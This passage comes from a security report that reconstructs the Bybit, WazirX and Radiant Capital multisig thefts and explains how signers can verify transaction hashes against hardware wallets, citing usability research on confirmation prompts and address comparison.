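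Players won less often without a confirmation prompt. Among the 39 people whose games followed a balanced schedule, the win rate was 21.2% with confirmation and 9.5% without, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Players sometimes cancelled a move at the prompt and chose another. In 66 such cases, the new move was better 45.5% of the time, equally good 31.8% of the time and worse 22.7% of the time.

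A pause therefore seems to help people catch their own mistakes. But a Connect Four player can see the whole board, while a phishing victim may learn nothing new by looking at a misleading prompt for longer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of error differ. Their result supports keeping the confirmation step, but it doesn't show that confirmation stops fraud.

### Comparing addresses

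Some checks, such as confirming a recipient, require no understanding of contracts. The user only has to compare the address on the screen with a trusted copy. But an Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, and people make mistakes comparing much shorter strings.

In *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation* (Blanchard, Selker and colleagues, 2026), 178 volunteers judged whether pairs of strings were identical. With the strings side by side, the average error rate was about 5% for 5 or 10 characters and 12% for 15. For short paragraphs of nonsense words, it averaged 40% and exceeded 60% in the hardest version. Laying one string over the other cut the error rate for 15 characters to 6.5%, but overlaying strings is awkward when one is on a hardware wallet and the other on a computer.

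The format of a code also affects how accurately people compare it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Dechand and colleagues in which 1,047 people compared key fingerprints, short codes that identify cryptographic keys. Participants were about 97% accurate when the codes appeared as sentences, 94% as decimal numbers and 90% as hexadecimal, the format Ethereum uses for addresses.

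The errors also tend to be the dangerous kind, in which people accept values that don't match. Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023), in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, asked 162 people to compare pairs of numbers with 20, 40 or 60 digits. Some pairs differed in only one group of five digits, just after the midpoint, because earlier studies suggested that people pay less attention to the middle. Participants accepted significantly more of these near-matches when the numbers were longer, but they seldom rejected identical pairs at any length.

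Wallet thieves exploit the same habit through address poisoning. They plant an address in the victim's transaction history that has the same first and last characters as a real one. *There Will Be Spam* attributes the method's success to wallets that shorten addresses and users who look only at the two ends.

Such an address usually differs from the real one almost everywhere in the middle, so it should be much easier to spot than the single changed character or group in the experiments. But it is hard to get people to look. In a 2020 voting study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, 40% of participants checked their printed ballots, and only about 7% reported an error when every ballot contained one. Given that result, the 71% of surveyed wallet users who said they check the recipient's address probably only glance at its ends.

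### Habituation

People also respond less to a warning each time they see it, an effect called habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that measured it with brain scans. The response to a security warning weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition, more than the response to ordinary software screens did. People who learn to ignore warnings in one place may also ignore similar ones elsewhere.

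*I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that most quantitative studies found users dismissing security notices more often than the designers wanted. Some researchers attributed this to habituation and others to misunderstanding. A better explanation can correct a misunderstanding, but it does little for users who have become so used to the notices that they no longer read them.

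Qin and Duan could not measure habituation, because their participants saw only six requests and typically finished in 16 minutes. The red label was new to the participants, but in daily use they would also see it when honest exchanges request unlimited allowances. Qin and Duan call for longer studies in real conditions to test whether the benefit lasts.

Designers can slow habituation by varying a warning's appearance. In a wallet, however, users who no longer know what a genuine warning looks like may find a fake one harder to recognise.

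Chen and colleagues suggest a light confirmation for routine actions and a full one for valuable or unusual ones. The wallet would have to classify requests by the power they grant rather than the money they move immediately. Otherwise, a phishing permit, which moves no money when the victim signs it, would get the light confirmation.

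## How Bybit's signers approved the loss of their own wallet

On 21 February 2025, three executives of the exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. The transaction instead gave thieves control of an account holding 401,347 ETH and other assets. Estimates of the loss range from just over $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, more than in any earlier cryptocurrency theft. The thieves did not steal any signer's key or exploit a flaw in the multisig's code.

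Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. The FBI calls the operation TraderTraitor, while most other accounts name the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking organisation.

Bybit kept the ether in a "cold wallet", a reserve meant to stay out of hackers' reach, and moved some of it every two or three weeks to wallets used for customer withdrawals. The cold wallet was a multisig that needed three signatures. It used contracts and a website from Safe, whose multisigs are among the most widely used on Ethereum.

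### From a developer's laptop to the signing page

The attackers reached Bybit through Safe. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) summarises the findings of Safe and Mandiant, a Google security company. On 4 February, a Safe developer downloaded a software project called "MC-Based-Stock-Invest-Simulator-main" to a Mac laptop, probably after someone tricked them into it. The attackers took over the laptop and stole session tokens, which show a cloud service that a user has already logged in. The tokens let them enter Safe's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account without passing its multi-factor login check. The developer was one of very few employees with this much access.

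Some details of this stage are lost. According to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*, the attackers deleted their malware and the laptop's command history.

On 18 February, the attackers deployed two contracts on Ethereum. Citing the forensic findings, Richardson (2025) reports in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* that they replaced a JavaScript file on Safe's website with an altered version at 15:29:25 UTC the next day. Any Safe user could have received the file, but it changed transactions for only two wallets. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), describing an interim report by the security company Sygnia, identifies one as Bybit's and the other as a contract that probably belonged to the attackers. They may have used this contract to test the code.

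Sygnia found the altered file on every computer that Bybit had used to propose and sign the transaction. Investigators had first suspected that hackers had infected each signer's computer. *The Bybit theft incident has taken a mysterious turn* (0x9999in1, 2025) points out how difficult that would have been, because the signers were in different places and used different devices and networks. But all three signers used the same website, so the attackers only had to compromise that.

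### The swap between the click and the prompt

To move funds from a Safe multisig, one owner proposes a transaction on Safe's website and signs it. The site sends the transaction and signature to Safe's server, and the other owners' browsers fetch the transaction from there. Each owner signs EIP-712 typed data with ten fields, including the destination, the amount of ether and the call to make.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the altered file. When someone using Bybit's wallet clicked to sign, the code saved a copy of the original transaction, then overwrote five fields and passed the result to the signer's wallet. After the wallet returned a signature, the code kept it and restored the original transaction. It also restored the original if the signer refused.

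| Field | Ordinary transfer of ether | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| `to` | the receiving wallet | a contract the attackers had deployed |
| `value` | the amount of ether | 0 |
| `data` | empty | a 68-byte call to `transfer(address,uint256)` |
| `operation` | 0 (call) | 1 (delegatecall) |
| `safeTxGas` (a limit on computation) | 45745 in one example | 45746 |

The code inserted the same values on each signer's computer and left the other five fields alone. All three signatures therefore covered the same data, and the multisig counted them towards the same transaction. For two other signing accounts, the code only reloaded the page, which would have made it harder for their owners to sign there.

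Safe's contract lets anyone submit a transaction once it has enough signatures. The attackers submitted this one themselves, and Verichains' *Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hot Wallet Exploit* gives the time of execution as 14:13:35 UTC.

### How a function called "transfer" replaced the wallet's code

Bybit's wallet consisted of two contracts. The first, a proxy, had the wallet's address and held its assets and list of owners. The second, called the master copy, contained the program that checked signatures and carried out transactions. Developers split wallets this way so that many wallets can share one master copy.

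The proxy passed every request to the master copy with an instruction called delegatecall. A delegatecall runs another contract's code on the storage of the calling contract, whereas an ordinary call runs it on the other contract's own storage. The master copy's code could therefore read the proxy's list of owners and spend the proxy's ether.

A contract's storage is a series of numbered 32-byte slots. Compiled code refers to slots by number, so two contracts can use the same slot for unrelated purposes. Slot 0 of Bybit's proxy held the address of the master copy. Changing that address would make the proxy run a different program.

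The `operation` field determines how a Safe wallet contacts the destination. With 0 it makes an ordinary call, and with 1 it makes a delegatecall, which gives the destination's code power over the wallet's own storage. The attackers set the field to 1 and supplied this calldata (with spaces and line breaks added):

```
a9059cbb
00000000 00000000 00000000 bdd077f6 51ebe7f7 b3ce16fe 5f2b025b e2969516
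00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000
```

The calldata has the same layout and selector as the payment of 100 USDT to the shop. The usual rules decode it as a transfer of zero tokens to an address beginning 0xbdd077f6. But the destination was not a token contract, and its `transfer` function only wrote the address it received into slot 0.

The transaction ran in four steps. The proxy passed it to the master copy by delegatecall. The master copy checked the three signatures and found them valid. Because `operation` was 1, it then ran the attackers' `transfer` function by a second delegatecall. Both delegatecalls worked on the proxy's storage, so the function overwrote the address of the wallet's own program. The execution trace that Cryptomedication, in *Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reproduces shows the change:

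```
slot 0 before   34cfac646f301356faa8b21e94227e3583fe3f5f   Safe's program
slot 0 after    bdd077f651ebe7f7b3ce16fe5f2b025be2969516   the attackers' program
```

If `operation` had been 0, the same call would have changed slot 0 of the attackers' contract and left Bybit's wallet as it was.

From then on, the wallet ran a program with two functions for emptying it, `sweepETH` and `sweepERC20`. The code that checked signatures was in the old master copy, which the proxy no longer used, so the attackers needed no further approval. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* lists what they took besides the ether: 90,375 stETH, 15,000 cmETH and 8,000 mETH (all tokens that represent invested ether) and 90 USDT. About two minutes after the transaction ran, the attackers put clean files back on Safe's website.

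### What the signers saw

The main first-hand account comes from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last. He said in a livestream that he had checked the web address and it was Safe's official site. Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Says $1.4B ETH Hack May Stem From Safe Wallet Compromise* reports that he also checked the destination on the page, which matched Bybit's warm wallet. Both checks passed because the site was genuine and the page displayed the legitimate transaction.

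Zhou signed with a Ledger hardware wallet. According to CriptoNoticias, he said its screen had not clearly shown the destination, only a block of code, and that he had checked this "not completely in detail". CertiK, summarizing the livestream, said more bluntly that he did not verify the transaction data on the Ledger before signing.

It isn't clear what the block of code was. It may have been a hash of the typed data, which some hardware wallets show when they cannot display the fields. In that case, Zhou could have discovered the swap only by comparing the hash with one calculated elsewhere. But Safeheron, which sells a rival system for storing cryptocurrency, says the device showed the parameters of a contract call, which may have included the wrong destination.

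Much less is known about the other two signers. In an interview that BlockTempo published in Chinese translation, Zhou said that Bybit's chief financial officer signed first and one of its co-founders second, but he did not say what they saw on their screens. Rivas and colleagues conclude that all of Bybit's signers signed blind. This is likely, since any signer who noticed the false destination could have stopped the transaction, but for the first two it is an inference from the outcome. The size of the intended transfer is also uncertain, as it was about 13,000 ETH in reports of the livestream and 30,000 in the interview.

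What Safe's website showed the second and third signers is also partly inferred. After the first signature, the altered code restored the original transaction, and the browser sent it to Safe's server with the signature. The two did not match, so either the server accepted an invalid proposal or it stored the malicious version. In the second case, the later signers would have seen the malicious version unless the attackers also falsified the display.

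Rivas and colleagues assume that the server accepted the mismatch. Safe added a check for exactly this error after the theft, which supports the assumption, but its server no longer returns the stored signatures for Bybit's wallet. The malicious code would have worked whether or not the server accepted the mismatch, because it altered only requests whose `operation` was 0 and so would have passed a stored malicious transaction to the signer's wallet unchanged.

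Rivas and colleagues' pictures of the prompts are also reconstructions. They show how MetaMask and a Trezor hardware wallet display the honest and malicious requests, whereas Zhou used a Ledger. In these pictures the two requests look much alike to anyone who doesn't know what the fields mean.

A signer who noticed the 1 in the `operation` field might still have accepted it. Bybit's cold wallet normally sent ether with ordinary calls, but the company had used a delegatecall for a legitimate transfer of mETH on 14 January 2025. The attackers' plan depended on signers not checking their devices properly. Ackee Blockchain's *A Safe Native Solution to the Bybit Hack* suggests that the attackers had learned through social engineering that Bybit's signers did not do so, but this is a guess.

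### Readable fields on the device

If all three hardware wallets had displayed the typed data field by field, their screens would have shown the malicious values, because the attackers controlled the website but not the devices. The signers would have seen an unfamiliar destination, no ether, 68 bytes of data and an `operation` of 1.

The easiest clue would have been that the request sent no ether, because the signers expected to send thousands of ETH. However, a token transfer from a Safe wallet also has zero ether, a contract as its destination and calldata that begins with a9059cbb. A signer who handled both kinds of transfer would have had to remember that this one was supposed to send ether. To spot the false destination, they would have had to compare it with a trusted copy of the warm wallet's address.

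Long transactions make this harder. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a proposal for binding descriptions to transactions, shows a hardware wallet displaying the 54th field of a Safe transaction for the user to verify, with more fields to follow. Few people would read that far carefully. GridPlus, which sells a device with a larger screen, argues that its product could have helped prevent the theft, but concedes that users would have had to compare the two requests themselves.

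If the signers had been able to read the transaction's fields, each would have had a fair chance of stopping the theft, and one refusal might have been enough. However, given how Zhou described his own check, it is far from certain that anyone would have refused.

### A descriptor for the Safe contract

In *Implement EIP-7730 today*, Trail of Bits uses the Bybit theft to argue for ERC-7730 descriptors, and Bruikman lists the theft among the losses that blind signing contributed to. A descriptor for Safe's transactions could have let the signers' devices show the routine transfer as a sentence such as "Send 30,000 ETH to Bybit warm wallet".

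The malicious request would have looked different. The device would have needed a second descriptor for the inner call, which went to a contract the attackers had deployed only three days earlier. Unless the attackers had got a false descriptor past the reviewers, the device would have found no descriptor and shown a hash or a warning about an unknown function. The signers would then have had to treat the missing sentence as a reason to stop. A missing sentence is much easier to notice than a 1 in place of a 0 if normal transfers always come with a sentence. People who often approve contracts without descriptors would probably have continued.

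The prompt would have been worse if the device had carelessly looked up the selector in a general list of functions, because it would have displayed a transfer of zero tokens, which sounds harmless. CertiK believes the attackers chose the function's name for this reason, since a function called "upgrade" might have alarmed the signers.

Delegatecall can also make an accurate description of the inner call misleading. A descriptor explains what a function does when its contract runs on its own storage, but the same function can do something quite different to a wallet that runs it by delegatecall. A descriptor for Safe therefore has to explain the `operation` field in words, for example "Give this contract's code full control of the wallet". It could also use the `mustMatch` setting to reject any `operation` value except 0. The signers would then have seen an error and had nothing to interpret,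 but Bybit could not have made its January transfer in the same way.

### A simulation on a clean machine

A simulation of the malicious transaction would have shown no ether or tokens moving, so a preview limited to balances would have listed only the network fee. To notice the problem, the signers would have had to realise that a transfer of thousands of ETH should change a balance. A more detailed simulation would have listed the new value in slot 0, but the signers would have needed to know what that slot contained. Software that recognises Safe wallets could have warned them that the transaction would replace the wallet's program.

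Getting the right transaction into the simulator is harder. The altered code swapped the fields only after the signer had clicked to sign, so a simulation started earlier from Safe's page would have run the intended transfer and shown nothing wrong. CertiK describes the same failure in the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, where neither the signers' reviews of the page nor simulations in Tenderly revealed the attack.

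A clean computer might not have avoided this. If Rivas and colleagues are right that Safe's server held the honest transaction throughout, a second computer that fetched the pending transaction from there would also have simulated the honest transfer. The signers would still have had to compare the fields or a hash to check that their devices were signing the same data. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends comparing hashes byte by byte on a separate workstation.

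A simulator built into the software that passed the request to the hardware wallet would have had better information, because it would have received the altered fields. But it would have needed to treat the typed data as a future transaction and simulate what the multisig would do once it had three signatures. An ordinary transaction preview would not do this, because the signers were only signing a message.

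### A ban on delegatecall

If the wallet's contract had blocked every delegatecall, it would have rejected the malicious transaction even with three valid signatures. Of the measures considered here, only this one would certainly have stopped it.

Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a simpler contract that could only send ether and tokens. Such a contract would not need delegatecall, and its typed data could show the recipient and amount directly. A contract built for one company has its own risks, because far fewer people test it than test Safe's. Banning delegatecall on a general-purpose Safe wallet also has a drawback, since Safe uses it to combine several operations into one transaction.

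The attackers could have adapted to a ban on delegatecalls. They controlled what the website sent to the signers' devices, so they could have substituted an ordinary transfer of all the ether to their own address. The contract would have accepted this transfer with `operation` set to 0. It would have taken the ether, which was most of the loss, but not the tokens. The devices could have displayed the amount and the attackers' address, which are easier to understand than a delegatecall, but this would not have helped a signer who saw only a hash.

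### A policy service

A policy service is software that checks each transaction against preset rules. Bybit could have used a short set of rules for this wallet: transfers only to the warm wallet, no transfers above a routine amount, and no delegatecalls without a special procedure. The malicious transaction would have broken the first and last rules. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service of this kind and think it might have prevented the theft.

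Safe's server treats signatures as public, so a monitoring service could have fetched the first one and checked it against the stored transaction. If the server held the legitimate version, the check would have failed, and Bybit could have had a warning before the second and third executives signed. But the warning would have helped only if someone saw it and called them in time. Once the attackers had three signatures, they could submit the transaction directly, without using Bybit's systems.

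A service with its own key could have blocked the transaction by refusing to sign, if the wallet had required its signature as well as the executives'. But it would have had to apply its rules to the exact data it was signing. If it had read the legitimate transaction from Safe's server and then signed a hash supplied by the website, it would have made the same mistake as the executives.

Bybit could also have kept less in one wallet. Zhou said after the theft that the company planned to divide its holdings among more wallets. He conceded that a wallet whose owners sign through a browser is not truly cold. Bybit signed for most of its bitcoin entirely offline, but it had not invested enough in its own system for Ethereum. Zhou called this one of his greatest regrets.

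### What Safe changed

Safe suspended its service after the theft, while Bybit still had about $3 billion of USDT in another Safe wallet. Zhou estimated that the exchange's other dollar tokens would cover customers' withdrawals for only six hours. The contracts on Ethereum still worked, but Bybit had no ready way to use them without Safe's website, so his staff wrote new software to get the money out.

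In its statement of 28 February (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025), the Safe team said that it had rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials, and that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in its contracts or its website's source code. Bybit said that investigators had found no compromise of its own infrastructure. Both statements can be true because the attackers replaced the file that Safe's server delivered, not the source code from which Safe had built it, and Bybit's browsers ran that file as they would any other from the site.

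The most specific repair was the new check on Safe's server, which compares the transaction, its hash and the signature. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the server rejects a proposal in which these do not match. This would have blocked the attack as they reconstructed it. Attackers who controlled the page could still get around the check by sending the server the malicious transaction with its valid signature while showing each signer a false description. But independent software could then find the malicious transaction on the server.

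Safe also changed the website. *Safe Wallet responds to Bybit hack with major security improvements* (2025) reports ten changes by 3 March, including displaying the full raw transaction data and removing some direct connections to hardware wallets. CoinMarketCap's *Bybit Hack Forensics Show North Korean Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion* describes the removal of the Ledger connection as temporary.

According to *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (2025), Safe began signing attestations for its software releases on 26 February. These let outsiders check where a release came from, but they protect a signer only if someone compares them with the files the website delivers. Rivas and colleagues also mention JavaScript pinning, in which a page lists the expected hash of each script and the browser automatically blocks any script that doesn't match. Pinning would have stopped the altered file if the attackers could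 not also edit the page containing the list.

Displaying raw data has a similar limit. The attackers' code kept the honest transfer on the page, so code like it would have shown that transfer's raw data. Signers can use the displayed data to detect a swap only if their hardware wallets also show the data, or a hash of it, and they compare the two.

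## Checking a group transaction without trusting its interface

A multisig owner can detect the kind of swap that deceived Bybit's signers by calculating the intended transaction's hash on a separate computer and comparing it with the hash on the hardware wallet's screen. The method assumes that attackers may control both the website and the computer connected to the wallet. It relies on the wallet's screen, the second computer and the owner's knowledge of what the transaction should do.

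### A payment of 25,000 USDC, step by step

Cyfrin's *clearsig*, a free command-line tool for checking transactions, comes with an example in which a Safe multisig pays out 25,000 USDC. An owner who has to sign this payment could check it as follows:

1. Learn the intended action through a separate channel. The owner phones the colleague who proposed the payment, confirms the amount, and takes the recipient's address from the company's own records. A chat message is weaker evidence, because whoever controls the colleague's laptop can write one.
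2. Rebuild the transaction on another machine, preferably one that nobody uses for email or browsing. For a token transfer, the owner can enter the function, recipient and amount, and the tool produces the calldata. For a complicated call, they may have to copy the proposed calldata from the website, which makes the next step essential.
3. Decode every nested call. Here the Safe transaction contains a single call to `transfer`, with a recipient and the number 25,000,000,000. Clearsig prints the number in this raw form, so the owner needs to know that USDC has six decimals.
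4. Inspect the target, the operation and the nonce. The target should be the genuine USDC contract, and the operation should be 0, an ordinary call. The nonce should be the Safe's next unused number, because an attacker can keep a signature for a later number until the Safe reaches it.
5. Compute the domain hash, the message hash and the final hash.
6. Compare them with the hardware wallet's screen. Some devices show the final hash, and others show the domain and message hashes from which software calculates it.
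7. Sign only if everything matches.

These are the example's values, with the calldata split into its three parts:

```
network       1 (Ethereum)
Safe          0x1c694Fc3006D81ff4a56F97E1b99529066a23725
to            0xA0b86991c6218b36c1d19D4a2e9Eb0cE3606eB48   (USDC)
value         0
data          a9059cbb
              00000000000000000000000092d0ebaf7eb707f0650f9471e61348f4656c29bc
              00000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000005d21dba00
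operation     0
nonce         63

domain hash   1655e94a9bcc5a957daa1acae692b4c22e7aaf146b4deb9194f8221d2f09d8c3
message hash  f22754eba5a2b230714534b4657195268f00dc0031296de4b835d82e7aa1e574
final hash    ad06b099fca34e51e4886643d95d9a19ace2cd024065efb66662a876e8c40343
```

(The remaining five fields concern fees and are all zero. The tool also needs the version of the Safe contract, 1.4.1 here, because the format has changed over time.)

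The owner should compare all 64 digits of a hash. Finding a malicious transaction with the same hash is not feasible, but finding one that matches the first four and last four digits takes only about 4.3 billion attempts. An attacker could find such a match within minutes on a good graphics card by varying one of the fee fields.

### When only the operation changes

Suppose malware changes only the `operation` field in this payment, from 0 to 1. This flips one bit of the 352 bytes that go into the message hash, but the new hash looks nothing like the old one.

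| Value | What it covers | Effect of changing `operation` |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the calldata | the `data` field | none |
| Domain hash | the network and the Safe's address | none |
| Message hash | all ten fields | changes completely |
| Final hash | the domain and message hashes | changes completely |

The domain hash is the same for every transaction from this Safe, so an owner who compares only that hash will find a match even when the transaction is malicious.

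With `operation` set to 1, the supplier would not get the money, because the Safe would run USDC's code on its own storage, which contains no USDC balances. If the target were an attacker's contract, the same setting could let the attacker take control of the whole wallet, as happened at Bybit.

### Batches and nested multisigs

Safe's batches normally have an `operation` of 1 too, because they run through a contract called MultiSend. The owner therefore has to check that the target is MultiSend and then decode the batch. Clearsig can't decode it, because MultiSend packs its calls into its own format, which ERC-7730 descriptors cannot describe. Cyfrin suggests at least comparing the hash in such cases.

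A high-value wallet needs a tool that can unpack a batch, because otherwise the owner would approve it without knowing its contents. Each call in the batch has its own target, ether amount, calldata and operation. The standard version of MultiSend also allows delegatecalls inside the batch, so an outer transaction that looks harmless can contain a dangerous delegatecall.

When one Safe (the outer) is an owner of another (the inner), the outer Safe's signers have to verify hashes for two transactions. The outer Safe approves a transaction by calling `approveHash` on the inner Safe, with the inner transaction's final hash as the only argument, so its signers see only a hash inside a call. They have to rebuild the inner transaction, compute its hash, and check that the `approveHash` call contains it. Then they have to compute the outer transaction's hashes and compare them with those on their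 devices.

### ERC-8213 and the tools that compute the hashes

Wallets have shown these hashes inconsistently and under different names. Safe alone has used "safeTxHash", "SafeMessage" and "SafeMessage hash". *ERC-8213* proposes that wallets always offer to show the final hash of typed data under the name "EIP-712 digest", and that they call the two parts "domain hash" and "message hash".

The proposal compares how three hardware wallets displayed a batch that approved and deposited a token through a Safe. The GridPlus device needed three pages to show the data, and the Trezor needed eight. The Ledger stopped before the end but showed the domain and message hashes. A digest is always 64 digits long, however much data it covers.

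For ordinary transactions, the proposal defines a new value, the calldata digest:

```
calldataDigest = keccak256(length of calldata ‖ calldata)
```

The length takes up 32 bytes. The digest deliberately leaves out the network, so the same call has the same digest on every network. It also leaves out the destination and the amount of ether, so anyone who relies on it must check the network, destination and amount separately.

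In the discussion of *ERC-8213*, one participant objected that showing a hash would not help much, since informed consent requires a readable description. The author agreed that the proposal does not solve blind signing and said it was for security staff and other technical users, but added that readable sentences still contain long addresses, which people check badly. The two approaches can work together, with a descriptor explaining the data on the second computer and the digest showing whether the device has received the same data.

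The proposal lists several tools that calculate digests, including safe-hash, safeutils, safe-tx-hashes-utils and swiss-knife. Clearsig can calculate them offline, and its developers test its results byte for byte against safe-hash's. They also disclose that AI wrote most of the code. An attacker who tampers with such a tool could make it print whatever hash the device will show, so two owners are safer if they use different tools on different computers than if they both use the same tool.

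The Universal Ethereum Signer, a program released on 12 November 2026, builds the proposal into a hardware wallet. Nicolas Bacca, a co-founder of Ledger, wrote it as reference code for other developers. The Ethereum Foundation funded it with a grant, according to Investegate's *Foundation Launches Universal Ethereum Signer in Beta, First on Passport Hardware*. The program runs on the Passport Prime, which costs at least $349 and comes from an unrelated company called Foundation.

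The fullest account is Basis Desk's *Ethereum Releases Universal Hardware Signer Reference* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's code repository. The device exchanges requests and signatures with the computer as QR codes, so it needs no cable or wireless connection. It shows ERC-8213 digests and uses no outside data. This rules out false token names and poisoned descriptors, but it also means the device can't explain a complicated call. Clear signing may be added later as an option. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Universal Signer on Passport Prime* (2026) adds that the program can use only keys derived for it, not the master seed from which the device generates all its keys.

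No human security reviewer has audited the code, and the project tells people to use it only with money they can afford to lose. That rules it out for a company treasury at present.

### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match, the device has received exactly the data that the owner checked. A match is not evidence that the data is harmless, because an owner who copies a malicious proposal from the website into a hash tool without reading it will also get a match.

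| What the attacker altered | Do the hashes match? | How the owner could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The data on its way to the device | no | by comparing the hashes |
| The proposal on the website | yes, if the owner copied it from there | by decoding it and comparing it with the agreed action |
| The recipient's address in the company's records | yes | by confirming the address with the recipient |
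| The device's software | possibly | by checking the finished signature against the expected hash |

The last row includes flaws like the one that let data change during a Ledger review. A computer can test whether a signature belongs to the expected hash before anyone submits the transaction. But if malware has already copied the signature, this test alerts the owners to the attack but doesn't prevent it, which is close to what happened at WazirX.

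### WazirX: two warnings that looked like faults

WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $230 million from a Safe multisig on 18 July 2024. Each transaction needed signatures from four of the wallet's six keys. WazirX's staff held five, and the sixth belonged to Liminal, a custody company whose website the staff used to prepare transactions. According to the exchange, quoted in Invezz (2024), three employees signed with Ledger hardware wallets, Liminal gave the final approval, and a whitelist restricted the destinations.

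Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* describes how the attackers collected the signatures. One employee tried to send GALA, a token from a gaming company, but the signature that reached Liminal belonged to a different transaction. Liminal's server, which had calculated the correct hash, detected the mismatch and displayed an error. A second employee tried to send GALA, with the same result.

Two employees then signed a genuine USDT transfer, but the third employee's signature was again for the attackers' transaction. This time Liminal's system submitted the transfer, and Safe's contract rejected it because of the wrong signature. The attackers had obtained one valid signature for their own transaction from each failure. They submitted that transaction with all three signatures, and Liminal's key supplied the fourth approval.

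The transaction worked much like the later one at Bybit. It replaced the wallet's program through a delegatecall to a contract the attackers had deployed eight days earlier. *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise*, a reconstruction from blockchain records, found that this was the only delegatecall among the 1,719 transactions the wallet had executed. An owner who looked at the `operation` field would have had a strong reason to stop.

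The same reconstruction suggests why Liminal's approval added so little protection. Safe's contract treats an owner who submits a transaction as having approved it, so Liminal's key never had to sign the transaction's hash. Liminal also seems to have compared hashes only when someone created a transaction, not when others added signatures to it. This would explain why its server blocked both GALA transfers but let the USDT transfer through.

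The whitelist should have blocked the attackers' contract, which was not on it. Liminal says it didn't because the fields its policy checks relied on contained details of a legitimate transaction. The whitelist may also have covered only ordinary transfers.

Where the attackers swapped the data remains disputed. Inc42's *WazirX's Crypto Heist* (2024) reports that the exchange thought a breach at Liminal more likely than malware on all three signers' computers. Liminal blamed the computers. The security company Mandiant later found no evidence of compromise on the three laptops, according to WazirX, as reported in Inc42's *Forensic Probe Reveals WazirX's Systems & Laptops Not Compromised*. This supports WazirX's account but doesn't prove it, since malware can erase its traces. Crystal Intelligence, a blockchain analysis company, concluded that nobody really knew how the attack had succeeded.

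The procedure would have worked in either case. The first employee would have rebuilt a GALA transfer on another machine, and its message hash would not have matched the one for the data in the Ledger. WazirX cites the devices, the whitelist and Liminal as its precautions, and it is unclear whether any of the three employees compared a hash. Liminal's server did compare the hashes, but only after the signature had left the device.

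Signers should therefore treat a signing failure as a possible theft of the signature. *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* recommends a 24-hour pause after each failure. A pause gives people time to investigate, but the stolen signatures stay valid until the Safe executes a transaction with the same nonce. WazirX could have cancelled them by signing and executing a harmless transaction with that nonce, 1718, from clean computers.

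### Radiant Capital: a simulation of the wrong transaction

Attackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, even though its signers made more checks than WazirX described. According to the company's account, quoted in The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*, they simulated transactions in Tenderly, verified the data and followed standard procedures at every step.

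The attack began on 11 September, when someone posing as a former contractor used Telegram to send a developer a zipped PDF containing Mac malware. SecurityWeek reports that the developer shared the file with colleagues for their opinion, infecting several machines. Mandiant attributed the theft to a North Korean group known as Citrine Sleet or AppleJeus.

The signers simulated and checked the legitimate version that the malware left in the browser, so their results were correct but did not apply to the transaction they were about to sign. The malicious data was visible only on the hardware wallets, and the security company Halborn says the signers approved it there without being able to read it.

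The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen* mentions other signs, "minor glitches and error messages", which were easy to dismiss because transactions sometimes failed for ordinary reasons. The signers tried again, and the attackers used the repeated attempts to collect signatures, as they had at WazirX.

QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* argues that decoding the transaction on a clean second device would have exposed the call that gave away ownership of the lending pools. It would have done so only if the second device had received the malicious version. If that device had loaded the honest one, as might also have happened at Bybit, only comparing its hash with the one on the hardware wallet would have exposed the swap.

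### Why three signers can amount to one check

The signers in the Radiant, Bybit and WazirX thefts had separate keys but no independent information about what they were signing. Radiant's three signers had separate hardware wallets and worked in different places, which makes it harder to rob or threaten them all at once, but one infected file still reached several of them. The common weakness at Bybit was a website, and at WazirX it was either Liminal's system or a single attack on three laptops.

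Suppose, using invented probabilities, that each signer's computer has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. If a wallet has three owners and needs all three signatures, the chance that the attacker controls enough computers is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. A 1% chance that an attacker controls the website all three use is 80 times as large, and adding a fourth signer who uses the same website would not reduce it.

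A larger pool of signers makes it easier to find three who are available to sign, but it can also make the group less secure. Halborn points out that Radiant's eleven potential signers gave the attackers more people to target. With the same 5% chance that each computer is compromised, the probability that an attacker controls at least three is 0.12% for a pool of five and 1.5% for a pool of eleven.

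A signer checking independently needs a different source for the intended action, a computer that has not opened the same files, and preferably a different make of hardware wallet. Not every signer needs all of these. If a wallet requires three signatures and has only three owners, one person who always carries out the full procedure can block a malicious transaction. With five or eleven owners, attackers can get the three signatures from other people, so enough owners have to follow the procedure that the rest cannot reach the threshold. With eleven owners, that means nine people.

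*A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* suggests choosing signers at random for each transaction, because attackers can see on the blockchain who usually signs. This would force attackers to infect more computers, but it wouldn't help against a compromised website.

### Time and money

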